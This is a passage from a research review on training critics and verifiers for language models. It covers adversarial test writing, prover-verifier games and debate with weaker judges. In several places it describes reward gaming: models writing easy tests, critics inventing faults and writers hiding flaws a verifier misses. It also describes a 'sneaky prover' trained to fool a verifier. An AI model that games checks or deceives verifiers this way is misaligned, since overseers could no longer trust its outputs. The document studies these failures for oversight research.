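For programs, the critic proposes only an input. The checker runs a reference program on that input and compares its output with that of the generator's program. The table shows the percentage of problems that two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved after training. "All tests" is AceCoder-Rule, which rewards programs for passing the dataset's existing tests.

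| Benchmark | Base: untrained | Base: all tests | Base: RLAC | Instruct: untrained | Instruct: all tests | Instruct: RLAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 83.5 | 84.1 | 85.7 | 91.5 | 90.9 | 93.3 |
| HumanEval Plus | 79.3 | 78.0 | 80.6 | 84.8 | 84.8 | 86.0 |
| MBPP | 80.4 | 82.3 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 84.1 | 83.9 |
| MBPP Plus | 69.3 | 69.3 | 71.6 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 73.0 |
| BigCodeBench Complete, full | 45.8 | 48.6 | 50.3 | 49.5 | 50.9 | 52.2 |
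| BigCodeBench Complete, hard | 16.2 | 18.2 | 20.9 | 19.6 | 23.0 | 24.3 |
| BigCodeBench Instruct, full | 40.2 | 43.2 | 42.1 | 41.8 | 43.3 | 42.3 |
| BigCodeBench Instruct, hard | 14.2 | 18.2 | 16.9 | 20.3 | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 28.7 | 28.5 | 28.7 | 34.2 | 34.9 | 35.2 |
| Average | 50.8 | 52.3 | 53.2 | 55.1 | 55.9 | 56.6 |

RLAC had the best averages, but its lead over training on all tests was less than a point, and it scored lower on the full Instruct version of BigCodeBench with both models. Its advantage in efficiency was much larger. It trained on 2,000 problems and ran 192,000 tests, while the rival method trained on about 22,000 problems and ran 7.86 million tests.

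The Plus benchmarks use the same problems with many more tests, so the difference between the ordinary and Plus scores is the share of programs that pass the usual tests but fail the added ones. If RLAC mainly taught the generator to handle neglected cases, this difference should shrink. Compared with the untrained models, it shrank by 0.3 and 0.5 points on MBPP and grew by 0.9 and 0.6 on HumanEval. In three of four comparisons, it was smaller after RLAC than after training on all tests. RLAC seems to have improved the programs in general about as much as their handling of unusual inputs.

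Training the critic appeared to help here too. The share of a fixed critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. That share can also fall because the generator makes fewer errors, but the generator facing the fixed critic ended up slightly worse than the one facing the trained critic. It solved 92.1% of HumanEval compared with 93.3%, a difference of two problems out of 164.

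### Program writers against test writers

*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to write programs and another to write tests that break them. Earlier work often used a single model for both. If such a model can see its own program while writing the tests, it can earn easy rewards by writing tests the program is sure to pass. Developers prevented this by hiding the program, but then the tests couldn't target its particular weaknesses. Because the two models in *Code-A1* have opposed rewards, the test writer can safely read the program.

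One example is a program that must list every triplet of numbers from a list that adds up to a given target, without repeats. The program passed all the human-written tests. Before training, the test writer tried a list of four zeros, and the program passed that test too. After training, the test writer tried [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1] with a target of 0, and the program listed the same triplet more than once.

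The table gives results on the stricter Plus benchmarks, averaged over 32 attempts per problem.

| Model | HumanEval+: untrained | HumanEval+: human tests | HumanEval+: Code-A1 | MBPP+: untrained | MBPP+: human tests | MBPP+: Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 63.4% | 71.2% | 72.7% | 60.9% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 77.6% | 82.0% | 83.5% | 63.1% | 68.1% | 69.1% |
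| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 83.7% | 84.7% | 85.2% | 72.0% | 74.2% | 74.5% |

Code-A1 matched or beat training on a fixed set of human tests in every case, though never by more than about 1.6 points. This advantage depended on letting the test writer read the program. When Wang and colleagues hid the program, the smallest model's average over three benchmarks fell from 57.0% to 55.0%, below the 56.2% it reached with human tests.

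Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, trained one model to write both programs and tests but rewarded the two tasks separately. The programs are scored only on the dataset's own tests, so the model can't raise their score by writing easy tests. The model is first rewarded for writing tests that agree with a reference program. Later, the tests must also make a particular wrong program fail. Requiring both from the start gave the smaller of two models almost no reward to learn from.

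The larger model, with seven billion parameters, improved from 14.4% to 24.1% on TACO, a set of competition programming problems, and from 28.6% to 37.0% on LiveCodeBench. Fine-tuning it on examples of good programs and tests raised those scores to only 18.9% and 32.1%. Xu and colleagues also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with RL on programs alone for the same number of steps, and it did worse than with the combined training. Practice at finding counterexamples therefore seems to help a model write better programs, even when the counterexamples don't affect the reward for programs.

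The model can also use its tests to choose among several of its own programs. No reference program is available at that point, so some of the tests will demand wrong outputs. Let α be the share of tests that are wrong in this way, and δ the share that are sound and expose a given wrong program, taking the wrong program that is hardest to expose. If at least one of *N* programs is right and the *K* tests are independent, Xu and colleagues show that

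chance of choosing a wrong program ≤ (*N* − 1) × exp(−*K*(δ − α)² ÷ 2).

More tests help only if they expose wrong programs more often than they are wrong themselves. But the guarantee is weak at the scale of the experiments, because with 16 programs and 16 tests, the bound is below 100% only if δ exceeds α by at least 0.58.

In practice the method did better than this suggests. When the trained model used 32 of its own tests to choose among 32 programs, its LiveCodeBench score rose from 37.0% to 48.8%. The untrained model's score rose from 28.6% to 43.0% in the same way, but it reached 46.0% when programs were chosen using only the few public tests that came with the problems, which were more reliable than the model's own.

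A critic's tests can also improve a test suite directly. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, Otterson (2026) planted small defects in four Python modules and had Claude Sonnet 5 write tests for them. The same model, acting as a critic, then saw which defects those tests had missed and wrote more tests. On average, the new tests caught 78% of the missed defects (95% interval, 59% to 94%). This task is easier than finding an unknown bug because the critic knew exactly what to look for. The study is a single-author preprint drafted by an AI assistant.

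### Training only the critic

All these methods change the model that writes the answer, so they can't show how much a better critic helps by itself. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained only the critic. They had already fine-tuned a second model to follow critiques, and they left it unchanged from then on. This model answered a mathematics question, read the critique and answered again.

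Rewarding the critic only for the second answer worked badly. When the reward depended on whether that answer was right, the critic became too cautious, protecting right answers but correcting few wrong ones. When the reward was larger for turning a wrong answer into a right one, the critic became too aggressive and spoiled right answers. Both critics had learned a general tendency to keep or change answers, much like the models in the earlier experiments that were trained only to resist persuasion.

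Xi and colleagues therefore began by rewarding the critic for judging correctly whether the first answer was right. They later added a reward for the second answer and kept some of the reward for judging the first. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, with a critic fine-tuned on examples for comparison.

| Test | Accuracy without a critic | With fine-tuned critic | With Critique-RL | Verdicts right: fine-tuned | Verdicts right: Critique-RL |
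|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 45.7% | 51.8% | 58.4% | 67.6% | 85.2% |
| GSM8K | 75.7% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 79.4% | 90.4% |
| AQuA | 63.4% | 59.5% | 65.8% | 68.7% | 78.1% |

The trained critic was much better at spotting errors than the fine-tuned critic. Its verdicts on GSM8K were right 90.4% of the time, compared with 79.4% for the fine-tuned critic, which did only slightly better than the 75.7% it would have scored by approving every answer. The gains in accuracy were large on two of the tests but only 2.4 points on AQuA, or about six questions. On two tests from outside the training data, accuracy rose from 80.3% to 89.7% and from 19.4% to 21.4%.

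On MATH, Xi and colleagues also found that critique used computation better than a vote among three times as many answers. This is a stronger result for critique than most of the group discussions produced, probably because of the training.

The checking is looser than in RLAC, though. A program checks whether the critic was right to reject an answer and whether the revision is correct, but nothing checks whether the fault the critic described is real. A critic could earn the full reward by rejecting a wrong answer for a bad reason, as long as the other model then found the right answer.

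### Whether this goes beyond correctness

The derivation shows that RLAC's objective is the probability that an output is fully correct, which confirms that robustness in RLAC's sense is correctness checked more completely. Ordinary training looks worse because it rewards programs for passing an incomplete set of tests.

One of Wang and colleagues' experiments supports this reading. They trained a new copy of the smallest model in the ordinary way, using a fixed set of tests from their trained test writer. It averaged 56.8%, compared with 56.2% for training on human tests and 57.0% for the full contest. Most of the small gain therefore came from better tests and did not require an opponent that kept adapting. The contest may still have been the best way to get those tests, because the test writer learned from the program writer's actual mistakes. *ATGen* (2025) similarly argues that a fixed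 collection of faulty programs limits what a test writer can learn, so its method keeps adding wrong programs that pass the current tests.

The difference between robustness and fuller correctness may not matter much to someone who relies on a program, since a program that handles an empty list is more useful either way. It does matter for how the model behaves in conversation, because the generator never has to answer the critic during training. These experiments measured finished outputs and didn't challenge the models afterwards, so they provide no evidence about hold rates.

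### Mistaken checkers and repetitive critics

When RLAC replaced the checker's verdicts with random ones, Qwen3-4B's FactScore fell to 0.607, slightly below the untrained model's 0.619. Random errors don't favour any particular kind of output. Consistent errors could do more harm, because the critic is trained to find whatever the checker will reject.

Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 1% of true claims. A method that averages over all claims loses about 1% of the reward for the true ones. But a biography with 24 true claims has a 21% chance of containing at least one that the checker would wrongly reject, and a good critic would learn to find it. Because RLAC's objective takes a minimum, that one wrongful rejection can decide the reward just as a real fault can. The generator would then learn to avoid true statements that the checker gets wrong.

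A checker can also miss faults. The programming dataset in RLAC had no reference programs, so the researchers generated them with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, one of the two models they then trained, and kept those that passed nearly all the existing tests. If the reference and the generator's program mishandle an input in the same way, their outputs match and the faulty program earns a reward. The existing tests are incomplete, which is the reason for having a critic, so they can't be relied on to exclude such references. RLAC still improved the scores, so these shared mistakes can't have been overwhelming, but nobody measured how common they were.

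The related methods depend on references too. Even after training, only 37% of the tests from Wang and colleagues' largest test writer were valid, so without a reference program most of its objections would have been wrong. The review *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) notes that methods that need no reference in use may still have needed one in training. *ACE* (2026) reduces the dependence by having the critic supply only inputs, not expected outputs, and observing how programs behave on them, but it still uses the dataset's correct tests to select programs for training. Where there is nothing to run or look up, another model would have to judge the objection.

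Even a mechanical check can give misleading results if the experimental setup is faulty. In Otterson's first analysis, a critic from a different company than the test writer caught far more defects than one from the same company (*p* ≈ 10⁻⁶⁵). Almost all of that difference came from a limit on output length that had cut off one model's replies.

A critic can also keep finding the same kind of fault. In the programming experiment, the fixed critic's tests became small variations on earlier ones, and the generator learned to avoid them by simplifying its output without repairing the bugs. Training the critic encourages it to look for new faults, but the generator may then forget how to handle the old ones. For example, it might learn to handle empty lists, spend several rounds on very large numbers, and then start writing code that crashes on empty lists again.

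Wang and colleagues guard against this with a "Mistake Book" of tests that past programs failed, which they reuse until new programs pass them. Without it, the smallest model's HumanEval+ score fell from 72.7% to 69.7%, though its MBPP+ score rose slightly. Its average over three benchmarks was 55.8%, slightly lower than with the fixed human tests. Because those tests never change, an old fault can't return unnoticed.

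## Solutions written so that a weaker checker can verify them

A checker can test a program by running it but has to read a written solution to a mathematics problem. A verifiable reward depends only on the final answer, so a solution can get full marks even if its reasoning is wrong or unintelligible. Some researchers therefore train models to write solutions that a weaker model or a person can check.

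### Right answers from wrong reasoning

There are 10 multiples of 4 between 10 and 50, because there are 12 up to 50 and two of them, 4 and 8, are below 10. Suppose a model divides 50 by 4 and rounds 12.5 up to 13, then divides 10 by 4 and rounds 2.5 up to 3. Subtracting 3 from 13 also gives 10. The model should have rounded down both times, but the two errors cancel. If the range ended at 48, the same method would give 12 − 3 = 9, while the right answer would still be 10. A program that compares final answers rewards both solutions equally, so training makes both the faulty method and the sound one more likely.

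*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports 131 flaws in solutions that reached the right answer, all written by a small model trained only on final answers. The most common flaw, with 34 cases, was using an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by *x* without ruling out *x* = 0. In 22 cases a meaningless procedure happened to give the right number, as when someone cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4. Another 21 were "miracle steps", in which the right expression appears with no derivation.

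The model may have memorized some of these answers. Mang and colleagues made it answer without any reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws.

Flaws differ a lot in seriousness, though. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) classifies 24 pieces of model reasoning that reached the right answer despite an error. In eight, the error was in an exploratory line of thought or the model repaired it. In seven, it concerned a side claim, and in another seven, the conclusion didn't depend on the faulty number or algebra. Only two lacked a valid argument for the answer.

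### Two solution writers and a small verifier

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a large model to write solutions that a much smaller one could check. This was the founding experiment for the approach in language models, and later work still builds on its design. The experiment is now dated, because it used models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school problems that would hardly challenge a current model.

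Kirchner and colleagues aim for completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the writer, or prover, gives correct solutions and the checker, or verifier, accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, including those from a prover trying to fool it. The researchers prove that an ideal version of the game achieves both properties if the verifier commits to a strategy first and the provers can write any solution. Real models meet neither condition, so in their experiment they look for approximations.

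The verifier is a small model that scores how likely a solution is to be correct. Depending on its instructions, the large model acts as either a helpful prover, which has to write correct solutions, or a sneaky prover, which has to write incorrect ones. In both roles, its solutions have to convince the verifier.

Each round first trains the verifier to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones, using a mixture of solutions from earlier provers. The provers then train against that verifier with RL. In the next round, the verifier's training data includes the incorrect solutions that fooled the previous verifier, so the sneaky prover has to find a different way to fool it.

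OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives an example in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly makes Shawna 9 but then writes that 5 × 9 is 36. By the third round, its arithmetic is right, but it makes Shawna five times as old as Aliya and gets 75 for the father's age.

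The reward depends first on how convincing a solution is. A solution that the verifier finds no more convincing than the average attempt at the same problem gets −1, whatever its answer. A more convincing one gains points in proportion to its score if its answer suits the prover's role, and loses as many if it doesn't. A reward that put correctness first worked worse. Under it, the two provers developed different styles, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the verifier learned to recognise the styles instead of the mistakes. Under the reward that put persuasion first, a very small classifier could tell the provers apart almost perfectly at the end of the first round but hardly at all in the last.

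Training also worked only when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth of that power, training became unstable. When the two were equally large, the prover was accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suggest this happened because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. Another possible reason is that a verifier able to solve the problem alone doesn't need a clear explanation, so the prover gains little by writing one.

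### What readability cost

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the large model only to get the right answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible.

They then asked 75 people to judge solutions, half of them right and half wrong, within 45 seconds each and without paper or a calculator. This produced 15,983 judgments. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from training for correctness alone as on less optimised solutions. Their accuracy on the helpful prover's solutions rose over the rounds. By the end, they judged these about as well as solutions from the starting model, which had learned from human-written mathematics.

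People's accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell from round to round, which suggests that the mistakes became harder to see. But this result comes from an earlier pilot with ten people, who had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. Fatigue alone could have caused the decline, and Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed.

The model gained about half as much accuracy when its solutions had to be readable as it could have gained from correctness-only training. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the original figures as 60% accuracy with the game and 80% without it. The trade-off may be less severe than this, because a developer could stop correctness-only training early, while the solutions are still readable. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge this option but knew of no principled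 way to choose when to stop.

A less obvious weakness of the human test is that people had to judge whether the whole solution was valid, but a solution counted as correct if its final answer was right. Anyone who rejected the solution with the two rounding errors would therefore have been marked wrong. If correctness-only training produced more solutions like that one, some of the apparent loss of readability may have come from people noticing real faults.

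### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kim and Lee repeated the game on a small scale, with Llama-2-7B as the prover and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the verifier. The untrained prover solved 9.6% of the test problems. It solved 57.0% after correctness-only training and 22.3% after training with the game. Training with the game therefore achieved about a quarter of the gain from correctness-only training, compared with half in the original. Kim and Lee point out that their prover had no room to reason before writing its solution, which may explain part of the shortfall.

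They avoided the loss of accuracy by using two models. The solver solves the problem, and the translator rewrites the solution so that the verifier can check it, without changing the answer. Accuracy was 56.9%, almost exactly the same as the solver's alone. Kirchner and colleagues had proposed something similar as future work.

This fix is promising, but nobody has shown that people find the translations easier to check, because Kim and Lee didn't test them on people. Their verifier was also only about five times smaller than the prover, while OpenAI's models differed by a factor of about a thousand in training computation. And although a translation may help someone check an answer, it needn't describe how the solver reached it.

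The translator also has to handle the 43% of answers that are wrong. For these, a translation that convinces the verifier less than average loses 2 points, while one that convinces it more than average loses at most about 1.7, because the scores are normalised within groups of four. The translator therefore still does better by making a wrong answer look fairly convincing, and the verifier has to reject it anyway.

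Outside these games, there is some evidence that accurate models are not the easiest to follow. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two weak models progressively longer parts of stronger models' reasoning, and measured the reasoning's usefulness by how often the weak models then reached the right answer. Across 12 open models, accuracy had a weak negative correlation with usefulness (−0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model but came 11th for usefulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the three most accurate, came first, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. Because the models differ in many ways, the study can't show that training for correctness made the reasoning less useful.

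### A verifier for whole proofs

Both versions of the game use final answers for training, which many proof problems don't have. Mang and colleagues instead trained a model by scoring the reasoning in each solution against a marking scheme for that problem. This made miracle steps 71% less frequent than training on final answers did. The share of AIME 2024 competition problems with at least one properly reasoned solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

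Shao, Luo and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek applied the idea to full proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). Mathematicians scored sample proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if they had a fatal flaw. A verifier learned to describe a proof's faults and score it. Its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the mathematicians' score.

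That reward has a loophole. If a proof deserves 0, the verifier gets full marks for scoring it 0 even if it invented the fault. The critics that Xi and colleagues trained could profit from the same gap. Shao and colleagues closed it with a meta-verifier, a second model that checks whether the faults exist and justify the score. Experts rated some of the verifier's analyses to provide training examples. The verifier's reward then became

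format (1 or 0) × closeness to the experts' score × quality of the analysis.

Because the three parts are multiplied together, a correct score with a wholly invented reason earns nothing if the meta-verifier detects the invention. On proofs held out from training, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. But the quality ratings came from the same meta-verifier that the verifier had been trained to satisfy, so the real improvement may be smaller.

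Invented flaws matter more when a proof has to pass many checks. In its most thorough search, the finished model accepts a proof as final if it passes all 64 checks. If each check had a 10% chance of finding a real flaw, independently of the others, a flawed proof would pass all 64 only about 0.1% of the time. But if each check also had a 2% chance of reporting a flaw that wasn't there, a perfect proof would pass only 27% of the time. If the verifier never detects a certain kind of gap, 64 checks are no more likely to catch it than one.

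The proof writer trains against this verifier. Shao and colleagues found that a writer tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws, so they made it assess each proof and rewarded an accurate assessment:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × closeness of the writer's own score × quality of its analysis.

The table shows what this means for a writer whose response has the right format, assuming full marks for the quality of the analysis. That assumption is generous to the two writers who overrate their proofs.

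| Verifier's score for the proof | Writer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |

A writer that can't repair its proof gains 0.24 by admitting the proof is flawed, and one that finds and repairs the flaw can gain the full point. Admitting a flaw always scores higher than hiding it if the verifier will find it, but hiding it still scores higher if the verifier will miss it.

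As the writer improved, its mistakes became harder for experts to label. In the last two training iterations, Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with repeated checks by the verifier and meta-verifier. They report that the labels from these checks agreed well with expert judgment.

Experts graded the final proofs for three competitions. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, plus part of another. Both are gold-medal results. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Its proofs for the problems it fully solved passed all 64 checks, and it usually identified the real faults in its other proofs.

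These are strong results, but they don't isolate the effect of checking the critic. Shao and colleagues didn't report how well the writer would have done without the meta-verifier or the reward for self-assessment, and the search used a lot of computation. Their own verifier also graded some of the other tests, including the one showing that proofs improve over successive revisions. In that test, a proof that fooled the verifier would have counted as an improvement.

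### Where proof critics get their labels

Later work has looked for better evidence about which faults are real. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) compares the faults a critic reports with those experts marked in the same proof, and counts unmatched reports as false alarms. This bases the second check on human judgment, but a model still does the matching, and the same prompt produces both the training reward and the test score. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, label proofs by agreement among several models and have people audit the labels. Their trained critic judged proofs in several styles more accurately.

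*LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean, a program that checks formal proofs mechanically, to label each step of 10,634 ordinary written proofs. On four of five tests, critics trained on these labels beat critics trained on human labels from an older dataset. The two groups trained on different proofs, so the type of proof may explain some of the advantage. All the faulty examples came from Claude's mistakes, so a critic trained on them may learn less about other models' mistakes.

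A critic has an easier job if it can see a reference solution. In *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026), an automated judge with a reference proof agreed with human auditors about whether a proof solved the problem in 48 of 50 cases. In the other two, the judge rejected a proof that the auditors accepted.

### Sounder reasoning or a more convincing form

A solution that convinces a small verifier might be better reasoned, or might only look better. Kirchner and colleagues found some evidence that the verifier learns to judge more than appearance. In later rounds, it got better at picking out the right solutions from an equal mix of right and wrong ones by the helpful prover, and new sneaky provers needed longer training to fool it. These results show that the verifier can recognise right answers, but they are little evidence that the steps leading to those answers are sound. The verifier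 learned from final answers, so a clearly written solution whose errors cancel out would have counted as a good example.

The sneaky prover's solutions also became mostly sound over the rounds, with the fault concentrated in one place. When GPT-4 rated short portions of them, the average rating rose while the worst portion stayed very poor. Rewarding persuasion alone didn't seem to help readers either. In another version of the experiment, the prover had no role and only maximised the verifier's score. The verifier became somewhat harder to fool, but people were no better at judging the solutions. The result for people, however, comes from the same flawed pilot.

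Much stronger models have trouble detecting bad reasoning when the answer is right. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) gave nine models solutions with right answers and broken reasoning. They broke the reasoning by removing a premise from the question, shuffling the steps, deleting an essential step, or replacing the argument with a circular one. The best model, Claude Fable 5, detected a problem in 83.4% of cases, and GPT-5 in 51.6%, although each of the nine could solve at least 94.7% of the problems itself. A group of 195 people scored 74.5% on an easier set.

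In one case, the solution stated that the number of trucks must be 20 by a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited it with a calculation it didn't contain. Models often solved the problem first and then looked for their own answer in the solution. In four open models, Sun and colleagues replaced the internal representation of the right answer with that of a wrong one, which often changed the verdict. Some of the missed faults are debatable, since a deleted step may look like an acceptable shortcut. People did little better than chance on those faults.

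Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, found the same pattern with a different kind of damage. They changed one number in the middle of each of 720 correct solutions and left the final answers unchanged. Three model judges accepted 93%, 98% and 92% of the damaged solutions, compared with 93%, 98% and 90% of the originals. One wrong number may not invalidate a long argument, but deleting the last quarter of the reasoning also made little difference. The two larger judges rejected far more solutions when the final answer was wrong, but fewer of these when the reasoning gave the same wrong answer throughout.

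These judges weren't specially trained as verifiers, but training on final answers would do little to discourage the habit, because a verifier can earn full reward by confirming only the answer. When a proof problem states its conclusion in advance, the verifier has no answer to confirm and has to check the argument. This may be why DeepSeekMath-V2 has the best evidence that convincing solutions are also sound. But its verifier learned from experts' scores for reasoning, and in the final tests a single model both wrote and checked the proofs. Nobody has yet shown the same result with a verifier much weaker than the writer.

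## Whether a critique helps those who must accept or reject the answer

Training a verifier takes many labelled solutions. A less demanding option is to leave the judge untrained and show it a critique along with the answer. Elasky and colleagues tested this on problems where the judge sees everything the critic sees, so the critic can help only by noticing something the judge would have missed.

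### A critic that is free to agree

In the tests, a strong model called the proposer solves a problem. A second copy of it, the critic, reads the solution and decides whether it agrees. The two then argue for two rounds, and a weaker model accepts or rejects the solution. In the one-sided baseline, only the proposer argues, defending its own solution. Most of the solutions were right, and the critics agreed with 68% to 82% of them.

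The problems were 976 programming tasks, where a solution must pass hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where a model must work out a rule from example grids and apply it to a new grid.

A judge that accepted every solution would look fairly accurate, so Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1. They calculate F1 once for accepting and once for rejecting:

F1 = 2 × correct uses of the verdict ÷ (2 × correct uses + wrong uses + missed uses).

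Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for accepting and rejecting. Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are right. A judge that accepts all 100 is 80% accurate, but its F1 is 0.89 for accepting and 0 for rejecting, so its macro-F1 is 0.44. If it instead rejected half of the wrong solutions and still accepted all the right ones, its accuracy would rise to 90% and its macro-F1 to 0.80.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems | Gain over one-sided defence, in points of macro-F1 | 95% interval |
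|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | programming | 14.0 | 10.5 to 17.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 14.0 | 6.1 to 22.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 15.7 | 6.2 to 25.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | programming | 1.4 | −0.9 to 3.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | programming | −0.2 | −3.4 to 3.1 |

The first gain depends on the judge's instructions. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and test the program itself, which seems to have led some judges to invent bugs in correct programs. With simpler instructions, Qwen3.5-35B did better without a critic and about the same with one, so the gain shrank to 7.3 points. Nobody reran the puzzles with simpler instructions, so the gains there may also be too high.

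In the three pairs that gained, wrong acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points as a share of all verdicts. The judges still accepted many wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions accepted fell from about 61% to 33% for Qwen3.5-35B, from 49% to 22% for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 70% to 47% for Opus 4.5.

Part of this improvement only undoes harm done by the one-sided defence. When Opus 4.5 saw a solution with no arguments, 16.0% of its verdicts were wrong acceptances and 21.0% were wrong rejections. Adding the critic's opening statement raised wrong acceptances to 19.2% and cut wrong rejections to 0.8%. For this judge, the critic helped mainly by stopping it from rejecting correct solutions. The other two judges accepted fewer wrong solutions with a critic than with no arguments.

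### What the critic and the judge each have to do

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only when it is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critique. The table, calculated from their error counts, gives the share of solutions that each party classified correctly.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Judge, solution only | Judge, one-sided defence | Critic | Judge, full debate |
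|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 78.3% | 80.5% | 89.4% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 75.8% | 80.8% | 90.9% | 91.7% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 63.0% | 69.7% | 78.1% | 80.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 83.3% | 81.9% | 79.8% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 74.9% | 76.4% | 76.4% | 77.6% |

In the three pairs where the judge gained, the critic was 11 to 15 points more accurate than the unaided judge. In the other two, it was 3.5 points less accurate and 1.5 points more accurate. The strong model was better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairs, so this difference alone doesn't predict whether the judge will gain.

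Better evidence for the first condition comes from an experiment that changed only the judge. Qwen3.5-122B, which had written the solutions and critiques in the first pair, now judged them too. Its macro-F1 with a one-sided defence was 80.5, compared with 69.2 for the smaller judge. The two judges scored almost the same with a critic (83.7 and 83.3), so the critic added 3.3 points for Qwen3.5-122B, compared with 14.0 for the smaller judge.

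In the pairs that gained, the judge's macro-F1 ended within about three points of the critic's. A judge that copied the critic would have done about as well, so we can't tell from the scores whether the judge weighed the arguments. A supervisor who can only follow the critic has no protection against a dishonest one, and these results don't cover that case because nobody had given the critics a reason to mislead.

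Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see whether the judges had done their own checking. The three judges that gained had checked the solution in 88% to 100% of cases, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 82% after a one-sided defence but only 31% after a debate, and Qwen3-4B's rate fell from 67% to 53%. No person has verified these ratings, but the drop for gpt-oss is too large to be explained by a few misread transcripts.

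*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes a case where a critic helped the judge catch a faulty program. The program had to build a tree of *n* points so that the sizes of all its subtrees added up to a given total. It rejected totals below *n*, but it should have rejected any total below 2*n* − 1, the smallest possible. Without a critic, the judge reran the sample inputs and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tested the program with three points and a total of three, which is impossible because the minimum is five, and rejected it.

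In another case, a program printed 4 instead of 1 for an input of 0. The critic named that input but misreported the program's output. The gpt-oss judge included the input in a table of checks, wrongly stated that the program treated 0 as a special case, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

These examples make the second condition plausible, but the five pairs can't show it is necessary. The two judges that checked less also had critics with almost nothing to add, so a more diligent judge would have gained little. To separate the two conditions, someone would have to pair a careless judge with a much better critic.

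Five pairs are also too few to establish a general rule. A property unrelated to the outcome would have a one in ten chance of ranking the three successful pairs above the other two, and Elasky and colleagues considered several properties. Both puzzle pairs gained but only one of the three programming pairs did, so the kind of problem may matter. The judge in that programming pair was also the best of the programming judges at solving the problems alone. In their shorter account, Elasky and colleagues attribute the result to a capability threshold for judges, and this explanation fits the data about as well.

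The problems also have to be sound. In an earlier experiment with BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, the judge accepted 30% of wrong programs when it saw only the solution and 90% after a debate. Elasky and colleagues blame ambiguous tasks and faulty tests, and an automated review later found at least one problem in 57% of the tasks. The team left out mathematics because models in its trials often reached the right final answer through nonsensical steps. A critic that correctly points out such a step pushes the judge towards rejecting a correct answer.

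### One critique or several rounds

A judge that saw only the solution and the critic's opening did as well as one that read the whole debate. In the three pairs that gained, the two judges reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. For the larger Qwen pair, the full debate used about twice as many tokens per problem.

More text alone did not help the judge either. When a second consultant solved the same programming problem and defended its own solution, the larger Qwen judge's macro-F1 rose by 2.1 points, which could easily be chance, and the smaller judge's fell by 5.6.

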